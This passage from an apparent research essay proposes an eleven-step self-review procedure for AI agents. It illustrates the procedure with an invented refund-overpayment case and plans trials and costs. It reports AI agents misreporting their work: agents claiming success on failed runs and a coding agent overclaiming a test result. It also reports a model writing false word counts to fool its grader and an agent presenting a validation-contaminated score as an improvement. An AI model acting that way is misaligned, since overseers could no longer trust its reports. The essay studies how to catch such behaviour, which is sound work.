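An agent that reviews its own work could use the same evidence as Echo, which doesn't do this or explain its mistakes. If a traveler changes the date of a flight soon after the agent books it, the agent has a reason to check whether it misread the request. But the traveler may simply have changed plans, so the agent should look for a mistake in the run record before saving a lesson. Silence is harder to interpret, since users who accept a bad result may not have noticed the problem yet.

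## A self-review procedure for an unsupervised agent

The evidence points to a self-review with the eleven features below, listed in the order an agent would use them. Trials with people or experiments with models support some of them. Others are inferences, meaning they address a known problem but nobody has tested whether they fix it. Nobody has tested all eleven together.

| Feature | Kind of support |
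|---|---|
| Record the plan and expected results before acting | Inference from human experiments on hindsight bias. |
| Trigger the review by rule, after failures and some successes | Model experiments for using a rule, since models often miss their own failures. For including successes, one weak human trial. |
| Work from the run record, not from recollection | Comparisons between human trials, though the two meta-analyses disagree. Studies of agents' reports point the same way. |
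| Review in a fresh context with no sign of who did the work | Model experiments. |
| Ask about decisions at named steps | Model experiments on locating errors, and one human study of how to word questions. |
| Write at least two rival causes, one of them the agent's own error | Inference only. |
| Test the preferred cause by replay or another external check | Model experiments show that replay separates good corrections from bad ones. That this leads to better lessons is mostly inference. |
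| Allow the verdict "no error found" | Model experiments, though none isolates this option from other changes in wording. |
| Store the lesson with its scope and an expiry date | Model experiments show that outdated lessons do harm. That an expiry date prevents it is inference. |
| Reward the report separately from the task | Model experiments on honesty. Research on staff appraisals points the same way. |
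| Send a random sample of reviews to people | Inference, partly from human trials in which individuals did better when an expert led the review. |

### An invented refund case

An invented case shows how the features work together. An agent handles refunds for an online shop. In September it saved the lesson "For late deliveries, refund 20 percent under policy P-3." On 1 November the shop replaced P-3 with P-9, which allows only 10 percent. On 12 November a customer writes that their €120 order arrived nine days late and that the shop owes them 20 percent.

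At step 4, the agent opens P-3 but overlooks its first line, "Replaced by P-9 on 1 November." At step 5 it confirms the delivery date. At step 6 it pays €24, twice the correct amount, and the refund tool returns "accepted". At step 7 it emails the customer and stops. Canale and Soulis built a simulated shop with a similar trap, an outdated policy stored alongside the current one.

### Recording expectations and triggering the review

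Just before step 6, the agent writes in the run record: "The policy in force sets 20 percent, so I'm paying €24. The shop's accounts should show €24 due." A reviewer can check the claim about the policy, and software can check the amount.

*Q-Reflector* (2026) describes a similar step for agents that operate graphical interfaces. A reviewing model writes down what an action should achieve and is told not to change this expectation to fit what happened. But the model can already see the result when it writes. A harness can prevent this by saving the agent's expectation before the tool returns a result.

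The harness should also decide when to start a review, because agents often don't notice that they have failed. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a small model could reflect and try again whenever it judged its answer wrong, but on two benchmarks it judged every answer correct and so never reflected. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on tools that had changed without notice. When the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience reported success in 347 of their 348 failed runs.

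Reasonable triggers include a failed external check, a result that differs from the recorded expectation, an unresolved tool error, and any irreversible action above a set value. The harness should also pick some apparently successful runs at random, perhaps one in 20. *SAMULE* (2025) describes an agent that predicts how a user will reply and reflects if the actual reply differs greatly. The agent itself decides whether the difference is large enough, but a fixed rule would be safer.

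In the refund case, the shop's accounting software calculates overnight that only €12 was due, and the mismatch triggers a review. Without that check, the run would look like a success, and only the random selection could catch the mistake.

### Two reviews of the same run

The harness opens a fresh session and gives the reviewer the numbered run record without identifying its author, because Khullar and colleagues found that models judge work more leniently when it appears in their own earlier messages. The harness initially withholds the agent's email to the customer and the accounting result. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) treats an agent's plan, final report and action log as three separate records. A reviewer can likewise compare what the agent intended, did and claimed.

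An agent's report can describe a real action and still claim too much for it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real client program. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt still hung. Similarly, the reply "accepted" shows that the refund tool took the agent's request, but it doesn't show that the shop owed €24.

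The reviewer then answers questions about particular decisions, such as which policy the agent relied on at step 4, what in the record showed that the policy was in force, and what the agent checked before paying at step 6. The harness saves the answers before it reveals the accounting result and prompts the reviewer for possible causes. The table shows a bad review and a good one.

| | Rationalizing review | Correcting review |
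|---|---|---|
| Event | "The agent looked up the late-delivery policy and paid the refund promptly." | "The agent paid €24 at step 6. P-9 allows €12." |
| Preferred cause | "The policy had changed recently, and the customer asked for 20 percent." | "The agent followed a saved lesson to P-3 at step 4 and ignored the line about P-9." |
| Rival cause | None | "The customer's claim of 20 percent misled the agent." |
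| Test | None | "Searching for the current policy at step 4 led to the right refund in 9 of 10 replays. Opening P-3 again did so in 1 of 10." |
| Lesson | "Stay alert to policy changes." | "Before calculating a refund, search for the policy in force that day." |

Every fact stated in the rationalizing review is true, which is why such reviews can be hard to spot. The policy had changed, and the customer did ask for 20 percent. But neither fact explains why the agent used P-3 despite the notice about P-9 on its first line. The advice to "stay alert" also gives the next run nothing specific to do.

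The reviewer can also test the rival cause by deleting the customer's claim from the message and rerunning the task in a copy of the shop, where no real money moves. The agent pays the right amount in 1 of 10 runs both with and without the claim, so the claim made no visible difference. If the developer has no copy of the shop, the reviewer can at least compare the payment with P-9 and look at how other runs handled late deliveries after 1 November.

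The verdict would change if the shop's document library had wrongly labeled P-3 as current, because the agent would then have made a sound decision using bad information. The reviewer should be free to write "no error found" for the agent and report the fault in the library.

That option matters because self-reviewers can be too strict as well as too lenient. In Tanveer's *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewed its own answers to 100 olympiad math problems and rejected 35 percent of the correct ones. A reviewer from a different model family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected only 2 percent of those correct answers. A reviewer that reports an error should therefore have to cite the step where it occurred and show what information the agent had at the time.

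### Storing a lesson that can expire

The outdated lesson from September helped cause the refund mistake. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) points out that agents' memory systems usually settle whether an entry is valid when they store it, and record nothing about when it stops being true. The paper proposes adding that information. For the refund case, the new entry might contain:

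- **Lesson:** Before calculating a refund, search for the policy in force that day. After paying, compare the recorded refund with that policy.
- **Scope:** Refunds in this shop.
- **Evidence:** Step 4 of the 12 November run, with the replay results.
- **Expiry:** 31 January, or earlier if the refund tool or the document library changes.

The lesson leaves out the 10 percent figure because the next policy change could make it wrong. The harness also deletes the September lesson.

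Xu and colleagues measured how much outdated experience can hurt agents' performance. When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, agents with no experience of the tool succeeded in 63 percent of tasks. Agents with valid experience succeeded every time, but those whose experience came from before a change succeeded only 23 percent of the time. Announcing the change barely helped. An instruction to read the documentation helped only if it appeared next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. The harness should therefore load the refund lesson next to the customer's message, not in a long list of general instructions.

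The harness should also remove expired lessons itself. In the benchmark *STALE* (2026), models that recognized a memory as outdated did not always act on the newer information. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), agents received memories that a later record had sometimes superseded, and they could find that record with one request. According to Xu and colleagues, agents rarely made the request when limited to two checks, but made it 88.7 percent of the time when allowed four.

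A policy can change before the lesson's expiry date, so the lesson includes a check after payment. Xu and colleagues found that checking the stored result worked, though it more than doubled the number of model calls. Saving the check as part of the lesson may make it a habit. When the researchers gave agents a prewritten history that included one such check, the agents copied the check along with the tool call and avoided most of the harm.

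### Honest reports and human checks

A developer who also trains the agent should reward its review for honesty and accuracy, separately from its task performance. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* takes this approach with confessions, and the approach can work even with a weak grader. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that had to write sentences of set lengths. The grader was bad at counting, so the model learned to fool it by writing a false word count after each sentence. The same grader scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. They suggest that admitting a failure is easier than inventing a convincing denial, and that an admission is easier for a grader to verify.

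But they also found that models confess less reliably when they were confused than when they misbehaved on purpose. The refund agent was confused and thought 20 percent was the right rate, so the reviewer still has to check the record.

People should see a random sample of the agent's reviews, including some with the verdict "no error found", rather than every review. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review less carefully when requests for approval come too often. If one review in ten contains a wrong diagnosis, even a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). The person checking a review should read the run record and form a view before seeing what the agent wrote.

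### A partial version from October 2026

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that already combines several of these features, called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Ordinary software divides the record of an agent's work into pieces of evidence, each with its source. It then groups what the user asked, what the agent did and how the agent responded, and links related groups. A model reads the result and picks out decisions the user should check.

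The researchers built this into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as three reviews with different triggers:

| Review | Trigger | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The agent reads a plan that it intends to carry out | Does the plan leave an important choice open? |
| Adjustment | A tool failure, a recorded ambiguity that matters, or a significant change to the plan | Does the change need more testing, disclosure or approval? |
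| Result | The agent has carried out a plan, recorded a limitation, or used 10 tool calls or 5 minutes | Does the evidence support the conclusion? |

The clock excludes time spent waiting for the user, and developers can change both thresholds. The agent must inspect evidence before it records a finding. For the adjustment and result reviews, a summary or a message that a command succeeded is not enough evidence.

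Sun and colleagues ran each of five research tasks twice, once with these reviews and once without. In one task, adding 80 training examples raised a classifier's score from 86 to 90 out of 120, but eight of the examples were altered copies of records from the validation set the agent used to measure the score. Without the reviews, the agent delivered the new version as an improvement. With the reviews, it traced the examples to their source, told the user and kept the old version. In another task, the agent had passed four checks of an online service by reusing a stored response. The review led it to report that it had not tested the live connection.

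The reviews exposed the main problem in all five tasks, but one run of each kind is little evidence. The review instructions also included checks, such as whether training and test data were separate and whether a comparison was fair, so these checks may have helped as much as the graph.

Tests of the graph alone are more informative. The researchers gave eight models records of real coding sessions up to the point where a user objected to something. The graph made all eight more likely to cite at least one correct piece of evidence about the disputed decision. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 48 to 60 percent. In a separate test on similar sessions, the graph cut GLM-5.3's false alarms from 36 to 16 percent, but GPT-5.6 Luna still raised false alarms in 84 percent of the sessions that needed no warning.

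The researchers examined what three of the models had missed in these sessions and found that the relevant evidence had been in the input every time. Better records evidently don't guarantee better judgement, which is one reason to ask about specific steps and test the answers.

Unlike the full procedure, the Codex system has the agent review its work in the same conversation, doesn't require it to write down rival causes and doesn't store lessons for later tasks. Its thresholds suit long research tasks better than short, consequential ones. The refund took seven steps, so the agent could have paid it without triggering a result review, unless it was carrying out a written plan.

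### Designing a trial

A trial could use a simulated shop where developers know the right refund and can plant faults. Every group would start from the same first runs, as in Tanveer's experiment, so differences between groups would come from what happens afterwards.

| Group | After the first run |
|---|---|
| No review | The agent keeps its result. |
| Second attempt | The agent starts again in a fresh copy of the shop, as many times as the computing cost of the full procedure allows. The most common result counts. |
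| Plain self-critique | The agent reviews its work in the same conversation, corrects it if necessary and writes a lesson. |
| Full procedure | The agent follows the procedure above and may then correct its result. |

Starting afresh may work better than reviewing a failed attempt. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small models up to eight chances to fix a failed program. Seeing the failed program and the test results appeared to help the smallest model by 12.2 percentage points compared with making no further attempts, but the model did 6.1 points better still when it retried without seeing the earlier program. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33 to 68 percent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 percent when they started afresh. The disadvantage of seeing the failed program disappeared in the largest model tested, which had seven billion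 parameters, so it may not apply to today's leading models.

All four groups need the same external checks. The groups that write no lesson should receive an irrelevant note about as long as a lesson before their later tasks.

The trial needs four main measures:

- **Repairs:** the share of wrong results that become right.
- **Damage:** the share of right results that become wrong.
- **Misplaced blame:** the attribution gap, along with the rates of excuses and false self-blame behind it.
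- **Later success:** the share of later tasks that the agent completes correctly.

The trial should count false alarms separately from damage, because a poor reviewer can look safe if the agent ignores most of its objections. In Tanveer's experiment, the self-reviewer rejected 18 correct answers. The model changed three of them, all to wrong answers, and kept the other 15. An agent that followed its reviewer more closely would have done much worse.

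To measure blame accurately, the trial should also compare the agent's own errors with outside faults that occur at similar points in a run. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), one set of agents traced a fault correctly 13 percent of the time when it began in their own simulated company, and 44 percent when it began in another. The difference disappeared once the comparison accounted for how far the agent was from the fault, so it did not show that the agents were making excuses.

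The lesson should apply unchanged to some of the later tasks, such as another late delivery under P-9. Others should come after another policy change, and some should concern matters the lesson doesn't cover, to show whether the agent applies it too widely. Researchers can also grade the lessons. *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores them from 0 to 3, with higher scores for naming the decisive step, citing only real actions and giving concrete advice. A generic lesson such as "Stay alert to policy changes" could score at most 1.

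#### How many runs

Suppose 60 percent of later tasks succeed without a review and 70 percent with the full procedure. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive and 80 percent power (the chance of detecting a difference that really exists), each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

That is about 350 runs per group, or 1,400 for all four. Each run should use a different task, because ten runs of one task provide less information than single runs of ten tasks. If the researchers compare the full procedure with each of the other three groups and split the 5 percent risk across those comparisons, they need about 470 runs per group.

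Using the same tasks in every group can reduce the number of tasks needed. If the full procedure succeeded on 15 percent of tasks where another group failed, and failed on 5 percent where that group succeeded, about 155 tasks would be enough to compare the two. Tanveer's 100 problems, with nine repairs and three cases of damage, were too few to confirm the six-point gain.

The next stage would remove one feature at a time. Nine of the eleven features can vary from run to run, but the separate reward and the sample sent to people need their own studies. Removing a single feature will probably have a smaller effect, and distinguishing 60 percent from 65 percent takes about 1,470 runs per group. Testing nine reduced versions against the full one would therefore take almost 15,000 runs.

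A design that switched each feature on or off at random in every run would need fewer runs. Each run would provide evidence about all nine features, so about 2,900 runs could detect the same five-point effects. But this design measures what a feature adds on average when about half the others are missing, and some features may work only together. For example, a replay can't test a cause if the reviewer hasn't named a step.

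Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea in *Knowing When to Intervene* to study reviews before an agent acts. Each time a customer-service agent proposed using a tool, they decided at random whether another model would review the proposal first. From 2,280 such runs, they estimated the effects of nine rules about which actions to review. Testing each rule directly took 456 runs and gave broadly similar results, though the estimates from the randomized runs depend on assumptions about how the effects of reviews combine.

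### What a review costs, and when to skip it

Replay can account for most of the cost of a full review. In the refund case, the reviewer replays steps 4 to 7 ten times with the correction and ten times without it, a total of 80 steps. Testing the customer's claim takes another 20 complete runs, or 140 steps. Together, the tests take about 31 times as many steps as the original run. If a run costs 5 cents, the tests cost about €1.60.

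Finding the mistake may cost more. Suppose reading a run record also costs 5 cents, and only one run in 500 contains a mistake like this. Reviewing every run would then cost €25 for each mistake found, or €26.60 with the replays. The lesson would have to prevent three more €12 overpayments to cover that. A shop that handles hundreds of late deliveries a month would recover the cost quickly. For a one-off task, the money spent on review would be wasted unless the overpayment could still be recovered.

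A developer can save money by having the agent read the run's record first and replay the run only when a likely mistake is expensive or could happen again. The cost of a diagnosis also varies widely by model. In Canale and Soulis's tests, run records averaged about 14,000 tokens, and models averaged between 1,116 and 41,704 reasoning tokens per diagnosis. Cutting GPT-6.1 Sol's reasoning from 3,385 tokens to 283 lowered its score by only 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. But Claude Haiku 5.5 did much better with longer reasoning, so developers should test how much reasoning each model needs.

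A review without an external check isn't worth running when the agent is already nearly always right. If software can verify the result and a new attempt is cheap and harmless, trying again may be a better use of money than a review. A weak reviewer can also add cost without any benefit. Tanveer's weakest reviewer roughly doubled token use and changed no answers.

Even a good reviewer may help with only some actions. Sawarni and colleagues found that reviewing Claude Haiku 5.5's lookup requests had almost no benefit on average, but a clear benefit for the subset that retrieved account details. With the smaller GPT-5 nano, reviews helped with canceling orders and changing items, while the result for payment changes was inconclusive. A developer could measure these effects in the same way and review only the actions where review helps.

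The harness should still review a few of the remaining runs at random. On 31 October, the agent was getting late-delivery refunds right, so reviewing them would have looked like a waste of money. The next day, the same saved lesson began causing overpayments.
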